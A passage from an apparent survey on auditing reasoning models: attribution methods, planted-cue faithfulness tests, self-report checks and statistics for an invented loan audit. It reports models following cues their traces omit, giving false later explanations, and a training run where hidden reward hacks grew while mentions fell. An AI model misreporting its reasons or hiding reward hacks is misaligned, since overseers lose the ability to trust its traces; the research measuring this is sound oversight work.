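
Macar and colleagues also studied how names influence hiring decisions. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates with the same résumé but different names. On average over eight résumés, the kinds of sentences in the trace accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions between Black women and White men. This figure comes from a regression, not from resampling, and the effect was statistically significant for five of the résumés. The 77.5% figure could be too high if some of those sentences only stated a decision the model had already reached.

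### The same response under two prompts

In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (October 2026), Im, Oldfield and colleagues looked for unmentioned influences at a finer scale. Two small models judged whether the person who wrote a post about an ethical dispute was in the wrong. In half of the prompts, the user suggested that the writer was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for a Gemma 4 model and from 72.3% to 62.5% for a DeepSeek model. A keyword search of 500 responses from each model found that Gemma acknowledged the suggestion in four and DeepSeek in 113.

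The researchers ran the model over a recorded response with and without the suggestion, and compared the next-token probabilities at every token. A large difference marks a point where the suggestion changes what the model is likely to write next. In one example, removing the suggestion made the model more likely to call flight attendants' "behavior" poor instead of their "service".

To find out where the model stored this influence, the researchers trained a small network to edit the model's activations so that its predictions under one prompt matched those under the other. The most important edits were often at words in the question or at spaces, line breaks and punctuation. They then tested these locations in the original model by copying activations from one run into the other. This removed 16.2% of the difference in predictions for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek, several times more than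 for randomly chosen tokens. Most of the difference remained unexplained.

These comparisons show where a mediated effect could begin but not how large it is, because a different word at one point could lead to a different answer thousands of tokens later or make no difference. The study also covers only one kind of suggestion and one set of ethical questions.

### Which effect each method measures

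The table compares what each method can tell an auditor about the retention thread.

| Method | What it measures | Computation | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE | Each message's share of credit along all paths in one trace | At least one pass per sentence removed | Opposing influences and alternative traces |
| FlashTrace | An approximation of the same kind of share | About one pass per round | Opposing influences and alternative traces |
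| DeltaTrace | Direct effect for one trace if the target is the answer; change in the probability of trace and answer if it is the whole response | Two forward passes and one backward pass | Alternative traces |
| AttriCoT | Direct effect of each message on each later sentence | About one pass per message or sentence | Influence that passes through other sentences |
| Behavioral counterfactuals | Where a change in the prompt would alter the next token | Two passes per response, plus training to locate the influence | Where an altered trace would lead |
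| Resampling in *Thought Anchors* | Total effect of a sentence in the trace | Thousands of continuations per trace | Effects of the messages themselves |
| Pasting traces, as in *Thought Branches* | Mediated effect, if the traces are a random sample | 100 continuations per cut | Direct effect |
| New traces for each edited prompt | Total effect of a message | Many full traces per message | Which steps carried the influence |

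None of the fixed-trace methods estimates the mediated effect on the probability of the answer. CAGE and FlashTrace come closest because they follow influence through the trace, but they use only the trace the model has already written.

Even with new traces for an edited prompt, an auditor who only deletes text can miss influential parts of the prompt. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) gave models lists of examples that fitted two different rules, plus one decisive example that fitted only the correct rule. In one task, Gemma-2-2B nearly always used the same rule when the decisive example was missing, and deletion ranked that example as the most influential only 56% of the time. In another task, where the model's preference for one rule was weaker, deletion ranked the decisive example first 92% of the time.

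The retention thread could have the same problem. If the model tends to answer 70 for any software company, it may do so with or without the analyst's message. The deletion score would then be near zero, which correctly measures the effect of deletion, but the auditor might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the analyst's message. Changing the analyst's figure from 75% to 60% and sampling new traces would test that directly.

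## Checking whether the written reasoning names the inputs that mattered

An auditor of the retention thread could read the reasoning trace instead of using attribution. If the model wrote that it relied on the analyst's sales records, the auditor could report that. This is safe only if models usually write down the inputs that changed their answers. Researchers test this by planting an input in the prompt and measuring its effect on the answer.

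### Planting a cue

The usual test has three steps:

1. Ask each question with and without an added cue, such as a line stating that a professor thinks the answer is B.
2. Confirm that the cue makes the model more likely to answer B.
3. Among the traces that end in B, count how many mention the cue.

The method became common in 2023. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) reviews the early studies, which showed that a model's written reasoning could leave out a hint that influenced its answer. By 2025, researchers had found that reasoning models mentioned hints more frequently than other models, but often less than 20% of the time.

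The second step can show that a cue affects answers across many runs, but not whether it changed a particular answer. Suppose a model answers B 20% of the time without the cue and 70% of the time with it. About two in seven of the B answers given with the cue would probably have occurred without it, and a trace that omits the cue may be accurate in those cases.

Many studies also count any reference to the cue as a mention, including one in which the model rejects it.

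### False evidence and bare assertions

Linzmayer and Elhadad planted misleading cues in 8,627 multiple-choice medical questions. After the answer options, they added either a made-up clinical claim supporting a wrong option or a bare assertion that that option was correct. They tested GPT-5.4, gpt-oss-120b and R1-14B, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

The bare assertion misled all three models more often than the false evidence did. GPT-5.4 chose the planted option 21% of the time with the false evidence and 49% with the assertion. For R1-14B, the rates were 63% and 73%.

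For 1,153 of the questions, another model checked whether each trace and each final reply mentioned the cue. Traces from the two open models omitted it in 2–19% of cases, depending on the model and cue. GPT-5.4's full trace is not available. Final replies from all three models omitted the cue in 10–93% of cases.

These rates include replies in which the model resisted the cue. An auditor needs to know how often the model gives the planted answer without mentioning the cue. We can calculate this from two of the reported results.

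| Model and cue | Replies that omit the cue | Of those, replies with the planted answer | Share of all replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B, assertion | 73% | 88% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-120b, assertion | 93% | 72% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4, assertion | 87% | 61% | 53% |
| R1-14B, false evidence | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, false evidence | 54% | 15% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4, false evidence | 52% | 2% | 1% |

More than half of all replies gave the planted answer without mentioning the assertion. When the cue was false evidence, replies that didn't mention it usually didn't give the planted answer. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of cue is present therefore can't tell whether a reply that omits the cue was influenced by it.

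Steering was much easier to detect from traces than from replies. The researchers had a small model read either the trace or the reply and judge whether something other than the clinical evidence had steered the answer. They set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of clean answers. From gpt-oss-120b's traces, it caught 46% of the steered answers, or 78% when its instructions described typical signs of steering. With the same instructions, it caught at most 32% from replies. The 78% is probably an overestimate because the researchers wrote those instructions after studying the same data.

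They also studied 40 R1-14B traces that reached the planted answer without mentioning the cue. Using the resampling method from *Thought Branches*, they removed the cue from the question, pasted in part of a trace and let the model continue. To give the planted answer at least half the time, the model typically needed the first 35% of the trace when the removed cue was false evidence, and the first 72% when it was the assertion.

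As in *Thought Branches*, the researchers selected traces that ended in the planted answer, so these percentages don't measure the cue's mediated effect. But searching traces for the cue would still miss some of its influence.

### Asking the model for its reasons

An auditor can also ask the model why it answered as it did. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* by inserting a reason into the trace. They asked three models for 50 kinds of list, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Without an insertion, the models included an expected item, such as Einstein for the scientists, more than 99% of the time.

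The inserted text told the model to leave that item out. The extreme version gave hatred of humans as the reason, and the plausible version gave a milder one, such as Einstein's popularity with pseudoscientific groups. The researchers then asked why the item was missing.

| Model and inserted reason | Expected item still listed | Explanation gave the inserted reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, extreme | 26.4% | 5.1% |
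| DeepSeek-R1, plausible | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, extreme | 8.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-235B, plausible | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, extreme | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, plausible | 13.9% | 14.2% |

The models usually followed the inserted reason but later gave a different one, such as a wish to cover more fields of science. The real reason was in the trace every time, so an auditor who read the trace would have found it. The experiment therefore shows that later explanations are unreliable, but it doesn't test whether traces omit influences from the prompt.

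The last column may also understate how often models disclosed the reason, because Hao and colleagues appear to have asked the follow-up question even when the expected item was still in the list. If all of DeepSeek-R1's disclosures of the plausible reason came from lists that omitted the item, its disclosure rate for those lists would be about 63%.

### Checking self-reports against deletion

In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) compared models' reports about their inputs with the results of removing those inputs. In one task, they divided a prompt into three parts, removed each in turn and measured how often the answer changed. They then showed the model the full prompt and asked which part would change its answer most if removed.

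One prompt asked how many hours two people would need to finish a 360-piece puzzle at a combined six pieces per minute. It also told the model to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. Claude Opus 4.7 did not follow that instruction and answered 1 in all five runs.

| Part removed | Runs in which the answer changed |
|---|---|
| Puzzle size and working speeds | 1 of 5 |
| Request for an answer in hours | 5 of 5 |
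| Instruction to give a smaller number | 0 of 5 |

When asked which input mattered, the model picked the instruction to give a smaller number. That was the only part whose removal had no effect, so an auditor who trusted the model's report would have named the wrong input.

Six leading models averaged 0.81 out of 1 on this task. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a random guess among three parts would score at least 0.33, and always choosing the most common answer could score more. Across all nine tasks in the benchmark, the best of 18 models beat such simple guesses by only 0.147 points on average.

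A model may have no special insight into its own behavior, either. After training on one of the tasks, a Qwen model could predict changes in Llama's answers better than Llama could. But another pair of models had an advantage in predicting their own answers, so the evidence is mixed.

In another example, an auditor would have learned more from the visible reasoning than from the model's prediction. A problem about two people's combined weight implied that one of them weighed 498 pounds, and the researchers added a note giving the recorded weight as 497. GPT-5.5 predicted that the note wouldn't change its answer, but the note changed it in nine of ten runs. In the run that the researchers show, the model discusses the note at length in its reasoning and decides to follow it.

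### Whether thinking improves the reports

In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) tested how well models that read both text and images could predict the effect of missing information. In one task, a model received either a film's plot summary or its poster and named the film's genres. It also predicted which genres it would name if it had both, and the researchers then gave it the missing one.

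For the typical combination of model and input, the model predicted that its answer would change in 9.6% of cases, but it changed in 70.1%. The instructions partly explain the low predictions, because they told models that repeating the current answer was normal if the missing item would add nothing. Removing that advice for two models raised the typical rate of predicted changes from 10.3% to 32.0%, still far below the 70.1% rate of actual changes across all the models.

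The main experiments ran with thinking off. Repeating them with thinking on for two small Gemma 4 models typically moved the gap between predicted and actual changes by only 0.2 points. When the models claimed that one input alone would have led to the same answer, they were wrong 24.9% of the time with thinking and 25.2% without it.

Thinking therefore didn't make these two models better at reporting what their answers depended on. Larger models might differ. In the benchmark from Zeng and colleagues, thinking raised the overall score for some model families and lowered it for others.

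### Similar reasoning for opposite answers

If a trace shows why a model chose an answer, the reasoning should change when the answer does. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested this with factual questions and documents that gave wrong answers. In one version, the model answered from memory, then saw the document and reconsidered. In another, it saw the document but was told to rely on its own knowledge.

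Eight models produced 71 pairs in which the same model accepted the document's answer in one version and rejected it in the other. The written reasoning in these pairs had an average similarity of 0.784, compared with 0.817 when the model gave the same answer both times and 0.140 for unrelated questions. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled that Tsutomu Seki was a Japanese astronomer who discovered comets. In one version it then partly accepted the document's claim that he was a politician, and in the other it rejected the claim.

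This is weaker evidence of unfaithful reasoning than it appears. Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge" before comparing the texts. A model would use those phrases to name the source it followed, so the comparison can't show that models leave the source out. The similarity measure also responds to the topic, and both texts in a pair concern the same question.

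Each model has too few pairs to compare the models reliably. DeepSeek R1 had only three and Llama 4 Maverick had six. GPT-4o, with 12 pairs, was the only model whose reasoning clearly differed when its answer changed. In the three models that exposed their thinking, the thinking changed more than the explanation shown to the user, but Gemini accounted for most of that difference.

### Judging which steps mattered

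A trace may mention all four messages in the retention thread, and the auditor would still have to work out which mention affected the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether a reader can identify the important steps from the text. They defined a step's importance as the change it makes to the probability that the model reaches its final answer:

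importance = probability after the step − probability before it

Each probability was estimated from 50 continuations. In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup. This sentence had no measurable effect on the probability. The model later wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the probability rose from 52% to 94%. Both sentences express the same kind of doubt, but only the later one led the model to find the mistake.

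The main test used mathematics solutions that Qwen3-1.7B wrote with thinking off. Only 1.8% of the steps clearly changed the probability by more than 10 points. Other models then rated each step's importance from its text. The researchers scored these ratings on a scale where random guessing gets about 0.02. A perfect judge would get only about 0.6 because the measurements are noisy.

The best judge without special training scored about a ninth as high as the perfect judge. After training on measured importance, judges scored 0.28–0.30 on solutions with wrong answers but 0.065–0.10 on those with right answers. The task may be easier for wrong answers because the important step in those solutions is often the one that states the answer.

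Du and colleagues also planted a cue in 100 questions about ethical disputes, this time with thinking on. The cue raised Qwen3-1.7B's agreement with the suggested answer from 37% to 95%. The share of responses with at least one important step fell from 58% to 15%. With the cue present, the model was usually likely to give the suggested answer from the start, and even a step that mentioned the cue might not make that answer more likely.

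This measure shows whether writing a particular step changed the expected outcome, so a necessary calculation has zero importance if the model would always carry it out. A direct answer leaves out every step, including the necessary ones, so the model might not reach the same answer without reasoning.

### When the trace and the attribution disagree

The auditor can compare the inputs named in the written reasoning with those that have high attribution scores. This comparison has four possible results, and their meaning depends on whether the attributions were computed on reasoned or direct answers.

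| Trace credits the message | Attribution | Conclusion from reasoned answers | Conclusion from direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Clear influence | The message matters, and the trace reports it | The message is a good candidate to test with reasoning |
| Yes | Little or none | The credit may be unfounded, or another message may supply the same information | The message may matter only when the model reasons |
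| No | Clear influence | The trace omits an influence | The trace may omit an influence, or reasoning may have removed it |
| No | Little or none | The test found no influence above its noise level | The message may still influence the reasoned answer |

Even when the trace and a reasoned-answer attribution agree that a message mattered, the trace may describe the message's effect wrongly. The auditor can check the direction of the effect by removing the message. If the model writes that the bank's report lowered its estimate, removing the report should raise the estimate.

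When the trace cites the bank's message as a reason for the answer but deleting that message has little effect, the auditor should also delete the customer's similar figure before calling the trace unfaithful.

A trace may be accurate even if it doesn't mention a message that has a large direct-answer attribution. In the earlier experiment on the word "some", Qwen3-8B's everyday reading of the word nearly disappeared when the model reasoned. A trace in which the word has no special role could therefore be a fair account of the reasoned answer.

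A message can change what the model writes in its trace without being mentioned there. So leaving an influence out of the trace doesn't prove that the trace had no effect on the answer, or that the direct-answer attribution reveals the real causes.

Suppose the model writes "75% seems high for this kind of company" in 50% of traces when the customer's message is present and 10% when it is absent, and never mentions the customer. It answers 75 in 20% of traces with that sentence and 90% of traces without it. The probability of answering 75 is then 0.50 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.55 with the message and 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.83 without the message.

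The message therefore lowers the probability of 75 by 28 points, entirely through the trace, even though the trace doesn't mention the customer. The direct-answer attribution in the original table was only −7, so it misses three-quarters of the customer's influence.

Turning on thinking to get a readable trace can also change the behavior being audited. In *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), Qwen3-8B had to decide when an assistant should speak in a group conversation. With thinking off, it spoke in 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. With thinking on, that rate fell to 23.2%, but the model missed 57.9% of the moments when it should have spoken, up from 2.6%. Traces from thinking mode can't explain why the same model speaks so often with thinking off.

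### How training can change what a trace reveals

Training can make traces less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example. Google estimated the effect of training directly on a model's written reasoning by looking at reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a good score in training without doing the task as intended.

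The training run was small and not part of any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run that didn't use the reasoning in training, mentions of hacking stayed about the same. This suggests that training on the reasoning taught the model to mention its hacking less often. Someone who counted only those mentions would have thought hacking was declining when it was getting worse.

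A cue test on an earlier version of a model may therefore be misleading about the current one. An auditor who plans to rely on traces should repeat the test after further training, using cues similar to the inputs being audited.

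## Planning an audit and stating its result

Suppose a lender has a reasoning model read loan files and answer "approve" or "refer", where "refer" sends the file to a human underwriter. An auditor wants to know which facts in a file influence the model's decision. Each of the 400 files contains 12 facts, including the applicant's monthly debts, missed payments and savings, and a note from the branch manager. No fact repeats another, and a file is still readable after any one fact is deleted. The model has open weights, so the auditor can read its logits and traces. The lender, the files and all the results for them are invented.

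The auditor plans four steps:

1. Compute direct-answer attributions for all 400 files.
2. Choose 40 of the files at random.
3. Measure reasoned-answer attributions on those 40 by sampling new traces.
4. Compare the two sets of scores.

The score is always the probability of "approve", even in files where the model usually answers "refer", so a positive attribution means the same thing in every file.

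In the first step, the auditor forces an answer, checks that it is usable, and reads the probability of "approve" for the full file and for each of the 12 shortened versions. That takes 13 forward passes per file, or 5,200 for all 400 files.

The files for the second step have to be chosen at random, because results from the files with the most striking direct scores would not apply to the rest. In their study of hiring decisions, Macar and colleagues picked eight prompts on which the model's decisions varied, averaging 46% "yes". They needed that variation for their method, but it means their results describe borderline applications.

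### The cost of one file

The third step is the expensive one. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for comparing two rates. With the usual settings, the number of traces needed for each version of a file is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the approval rates with and without the fact. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false finding to 5% when the fact has no effect. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the chosen size, which is the test's power.

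Suppose the auditor wants to detect a change of 0.1 from a rate of about 0.5. Since p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, using 0.25 for both versions gives a conservative sample size of 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.01 = 392 traces for each version. The full file and 12 removals then need 13 × 392 = 5,096 traces. At 1,000 tokens per trace, that is about 5.1 million forward passes for one file, compared with 13 for the direct answer.

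Calculations of this kind work reasonably well on real data. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) used a related formula to plan comparisons between pairs of models. For each of three pairs, the researchers drew 1,000 samples of the planned size and detected the difference in 80–83% of them, close to the 80% target.

Detecting an effect takes fewer traces than measuring its size. With 392 traces per version, a measured change of 10 points has a 95% interval of about 3 to 17 points. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either side would take about 770 traces per version, or roughly 10,000 for the file. Shapley values would take far more, about 1.6 million, because 12 facts form 4,096 possible sets and each set would need 392 traces.

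In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) used far fewer traces per prompt. They removed one statement, paragraph or piece of evidence at a time from thousands of prompts and ran a reasoning model 10 times on each version. With 10 runs, one can reliably detect only changes of about 63 points from a rate near 0.5. This mattered less because they used the scores to train another model, and much of the noise averages out over many examples.

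Two of their other choices would not suit the loan audit. They kept only prompts on which the model gave the same answer in at least 70% of runs, which would leave out borderline applicants. They also set negative scores to zero, which would hide facts that make approval less likely.

### Spending fewer traces

The table shows how the cost for one file changes with the plan.

| Plan | Traces per version | Versions | Total traces |
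|---|---|---|---|
| Detect 10 points, all 12 facts | 392 | 13 | 5,096 |
| Detect 20 points, all 12 facts | 98 | 13 | 1,274 |
| Detect 10 points, top three facts | 392 | 4 | 1,568 |
| As the first plan, corrected for 12 comparisons | 687 | 13 | 8,931 |
| As the third plan, corrected for three comparisons | 523 | 4 | 2,092 |

Doubling the smallest effect an audit is designed to detect cuts the number of samples it needs to a quarter. The auditor should choose that effect size before seeing any results, based on what would matter to applicants.

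The corrections are necessary because every test is another chance of a false finding. If none of the 12 facts mattered and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. For 12 tests, this raises the 1.96 in the formula to 2.87 and the required sample size by three-quarters.

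Testing only the facts with the highest direct scores saves the most traces while keeping the 10-point target, but the auditor would miss any fact that matters only when the model reasons. Adding two randomly chosen lower-ranked facts gives some protection against this and requires another 784 traces, before any correction.

Each of the 12 comparisons uses the traces from the full file, so extra traces there make all of them more precise. The audit can therefore reach the same precision with 3,911 traces instead of 5,096, using 875 for the full file and 253 for each shortened version.

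A trained predictor might eventually replace some of the sampling. Levy and colleagues built one that uses a single trace to predict how much each part of the prompt mattered. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the measured effects for one reasoning model and 0.65 for another. A much simpler score, based on the final answer's attention to each part of the prompt, had correlations of only 0.16 and 0.02. Training the predictor still takes thousands of measured examples, so it would help a lender with a steady flow of files more than an auditor with 400 files.

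### Pooling over files

The auditor can also spread the traces over many files and measure each fact's average influence. In this audit, the model writes 20 traces for each version of each of the 40 files. That makes 800 traces per version and 10,400 in total, about a twentieth of the number needed to study each file at the precision planned for a single file.

A simple average could be misleading because a fact can help one applicant and hurt another. Large savings make approval more likely and small savings make it less likely, so the average effect of savings might be near zero. The auditor therefore reverses the sign of a reasoned score wherever the direct score is negative. The average then measures how far the fact moved reasoned answers in the direction the direct answers predicted.

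Averaging the absolute values of the reasoned scores would work less well, because random noise also raises that average. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) had this problem in *The Illusion of Robustness* when they measured how much irrelevant text changes answers. They estimated the noise by comparing groups of answers drawn from the same unedited prompt, then subtracted it.

The precision of the average depends on whether the auditor wants to describe only these 40 files or others like them. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes between noise from sampling a model's answers and noise from the choice of questions. For the 40 files alone, only the sampling noise counts. The standard error is then √(0.5/800) = 0.025, and the smallest change the auditor can reliably detect is 2.8 times that, or 7 points.

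For the result to apply to similar files as well, the auditor has to allow for variation between files. If a fact's effect typically varies by 15 points from file to file, the standard error is √(0.15²/40 + 0.5/800) = 0.034. The smallest detectable effect rises to about 10 points, or 13 after correcting for 12 comparisons. An auditor who treated the 800 traces as 800 independent applicants would leave out this variation. Naqvi and colleagues describe the same mistake in education research, when researchers treat learners from one classroom as unrelated.

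If the auditor needed only the average, using all 400 files with two traces per version would be better, lowering the uncorrected figure to about 7 points. But the auditor also needs a score for each fact in each file to compare with the direct scores, and two traces give almost no information about an individual file.

Even 20 traces are too few to draw conclusions about one applicant. A change within one applicant's file has to reach about 31 points to be statistically significant, so if the true effect is 10 points, any significant result will greatly exaggerate it.

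### Checking the measurements

A model's answer may change just because the text is different. Zhang and colleagues put nonsense words in front of test questions. On a broad test of academic knowledge, GPT-5.4 without reasoning lost only 2.1 points of accuracy overall, but it lost an average of 26.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions. Even ten tokens of nonsense had some effect.

The auditor therefore adds a neutral edit, such as deleting the file's reference number. The edit requires 800 more traces, plus one forward pass per file for the direct answers. If the neutral edit moves direct answers by 5 points on average, a fact that scores 5 points may have no real influence. This problem may be worse for direct answers, since a little reasoning made GPT-5.4 much more stable.

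As a second check, which needs no new traces, the auditor randomly splits the traces for the full files into two groups and compares their approval rates, which should differ only by chance. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, ran this kind of test on 40 versions of two models and found a significant difference in two cases, as expected at the 5% level. But results for the same unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between servers, so the auditor should run all versions of a file on the same server.

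### The noise ceiling

The auditor correlates the direct and reasoned scores over all 480 file-fact pairs to find out whether they follow the same pattern. The 12 reasoned scores for a file share the same full-file traces, so an error in those traces raises or lowers all 12 together. The auditor removes this shared error by subtracting each file's average from its 12 scores, and does the same to the direct scores.

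Sampling noise makes the correlation smaller than it would otherwise be. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, define a score's reliability as the share of the differences between items that would reappear if researchers repeated the measurement. Even if the two sets of true scores match perfectly, the expected correlation is only about

√(reliability of direct scores × reliability of reasoned scores)

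The noise ceiling is the highest correlation to expect between the direct and reasoned scores, given how reliable each set is. If the reliability is 1.0 for the direct scores and 0.6 for the reasoned ones, the ceiling is √(1.0 × 0.6), or about 0.77. A measured correlation of 0.74 would then be almost as high as it could be, although on its own it might suggest an imperfect match.

The auditor can estimate the reliability from the traces already collected:

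1. Divide the 20 traces for each version at random into two groups of 10, including those for the full file.
2. Compute all 480 reasoned scores separately from each half.
3. Correlate the two sets of scores. Suppose the result is 0.43.
4. Apply the Spearman–Brown formula, which allows for each half having only half the data: 2 × 0.43 / (1 + 0.43) = 0.60.

According to *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026), researchers use the same method for brain recordings and average the results over several random splits. The auditor should also average over several splits, since a single split may be unusual by chance.

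Dividing the measured correlation by the ceiling gives an estimate of the true one, here 0.74 / 0.77 = 0.96, but the estimate can be badly wrong when the reliability is low. When Li and Ni applied this correction to two measures of how difficult images are to classify, 70 of 100 classes had correlations above 1 in absolute value, which is impossible. They recommend correcting only when both reliabilities are clearly above zero, and even then dividing by cautious estimates. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) treats an effect as unresolvable if the two halves correlate below 0.3. A low correlation between such an effect and another measure doesn't show that the two are unrelated.

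The direct scores have a reliability of 1.0 only if the auditor repeats the same prompt. Changing the order of the facts or the wording of the question could change the scores. When Li and Ni measured how difficult test questions were for several models, a single combination of wording and answer order had a reliability of at most 0.65. If the direct loan scores had a reliability of 0.65, the ceiling would fall to √(0.65 × 0.6) = 0.62. Averaging them over ten layouts would raise their reliability to about 0.95 and take only 130 forward passes per file. The auditor should then use the same mix of layouts for the reasoned answers.

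### Three possible results

The table gives three invented outcomes for the 40 files, with the four facts of most interest. The first four rows show average influence in points. The margins are 95% intervals, adjusted for the number of comparisons.

| | Direct | Same order and size | Same order, half the size | Different order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's note | 41 | 39 | 21 | 3 |
| Monthly debts | 22 | 24 | 11 | 26 |
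| Missed payments | 12 | 11 | 6 | 15 |
| Savings | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Margin for one fact | | ±10 | ±8 | ±10 |
| Margin for the gap between two facts | | ±12 | ±9 | ±12 |
| Reliability | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Noise ceiling | | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Measured correlation | | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.21 |

**Same order and size.** The auditor may write:

> When the model reasoned, the manager's note had the largest average influence on approval, about 39 points (95% interval 29 to 49). The direct-answer figure was similar, so we used direct answers to estimate the note's average influence in the other 360 files.

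This would claim too much:

> Direct-answer attributions show how the model reasons about loan applications.

The audit compared how much the facts influenced two answers, and did not examine the steps between the facts and the reasoned answer. Two similar averages don't prove that the effects are equal. Kaplan recommends reporting the smallest range centered on zero that contains the 90% interval for the difference. Here the difference is −2 points. If its standard error is also 3.4 points, the interval runs from about −8 to +4, so the auditor can say that the two averages are within 8 points of each other.

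**Same order, half the size.** A correlation of 0.49 looks poor, but it is close to the ceiling of 0.52. Halving every true score cuts the variation between scores to a quarter, while the noise stays the same. The ratio of real variation to noise falls from 60:40 to 15:40, which gives a reliability of 15/55 = 0.27. Restoring it to 0.60 would take four times as many traces. The auditor may write:

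The manager's note had the largest average influence on both kinds of answer, about 41 points on direct answers and 21 on reasoned ones.

This would claim too much:

> Reasoning halves the influence of every fact, so dividing a direct score by two gives the reasoned score.

The figures for the weaker facts are too uncertain to support a common factor. The 5-point gap between monthly debts and missed payments is also within the margin of error, so the audit shows which fact is strongest but not how all the facts rank.

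**Different order.** The auditor may write:

> The manager's note had the most influence on direct answers, but monthly debts had more influence than the note when the model reasoned. Direct-answer attributions did not reliably identify the most influential facts in these files.

This would claim too much:

> The model ignores the manager's note when it reasons.

With a margin of error of 10 points either way, an average of 3 points is compatible with an effect of up to 13. The note could also have large effects in individual files that cancel out in the average, if reasoning kept the direction of its effect in some files and reversed it in others. The auditor also cannot say that monthly debts had the most influence, because their lead over missed payments is only 11 points.

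Whatever the outcome, the auditor should state the model version, the reasoning setting, how the facts were removed and which files the result covers. Changing only the reasoning setting can change the result. Kaplan trained one copy of Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful and another on correct advice only. He asked both whether they would take more resources or power than a task needed. With reasoning off, the first copy gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often than the second. With reasoning on, the gap was about 1 point, too small to distinguish from zero.

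### When the model is closed

Many companies can access the models they use only through a provider's interface, so how much of the audit is possible depends on what the provider allows.

| Access | Direct scores | Reasoned scores | Separate direct and mediated effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | From logits | By resampling | Possible |
| Thinking can be off, probabilities available | From probabilities | By resampling | Usually impossible |
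| Thinking can be off, probabilities hidden | By sampling short replies | By resampling | Usually impossible |
| Always reasons | Unavailable | By resampling | Usually impossible |

Reasoned scores remain possible in every case because the auditor needs only the final answers. The loan audit would still take 10,400 runs.

If the provider hides probabilities but lets users turn thinking off, the auditor can request just the answer many times and count the approvals. The 5,096 replies for one file would take about 25,000 tokens at five tokens each. The auditor still needs to make the usual check for written reasoning in the replies. The direct scores would also contain sampling noise, so if their reliability is 0.8, the noise ceiling falls from 0.77 to √(0.8 × 0.6) = 0.69.

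The available settings differ even between models from the same company. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejects the ordinary setting for disabling thinking, but another setting stops it from thinking before it replies, except at the two highest effort levels. The documentation for Inspect, a testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute, lists GPT-6 Sol as able to run without reasoning. GPT-6 Astra always reasons, and it also rejects any temperature setting, which would control how random its sampling is.

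According to the same documentation, GPT-5.6 models may skip reasoning on easy prompts, even at high effort. Deleting a fact could therefore change whether the model reasons at all, so the auditor should record the number of reasoning tokens for every run.

Closed models also limit what the auditor can learn from traces. Anthropic never returns the raw reasoning of its Claude models, only a summary written by a different model, or nothing. An auditor can quote the summary but can't conclude that a fact missing from it was also missing from the reasoning. To separate direct from mediated effects, the auditor would have to hold a trace fixed while changing the prompt before it. According to an Anthropic support article, the interface returns an error for affected accounts when the text before an earlier thinking block is changed. The auditor can avoid the error by dropping the block, but then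 the model no longer has the trace.

For a model that always reasons, the auditor has no direct scores to test and no cheap way to extend the findings to the other 360 files. A supported conclusion might read:

> Deleting the manager's note lowered the approval rate from 62% to 41% across 40 randomly chosen files, with 800 runs of each version. We could not obtain direct answers or full reasoning traces.

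The final answers alone don't support the further claim that the note influenced the decision through the model's reasoning, because they can't distinguish that route from a direct effect.
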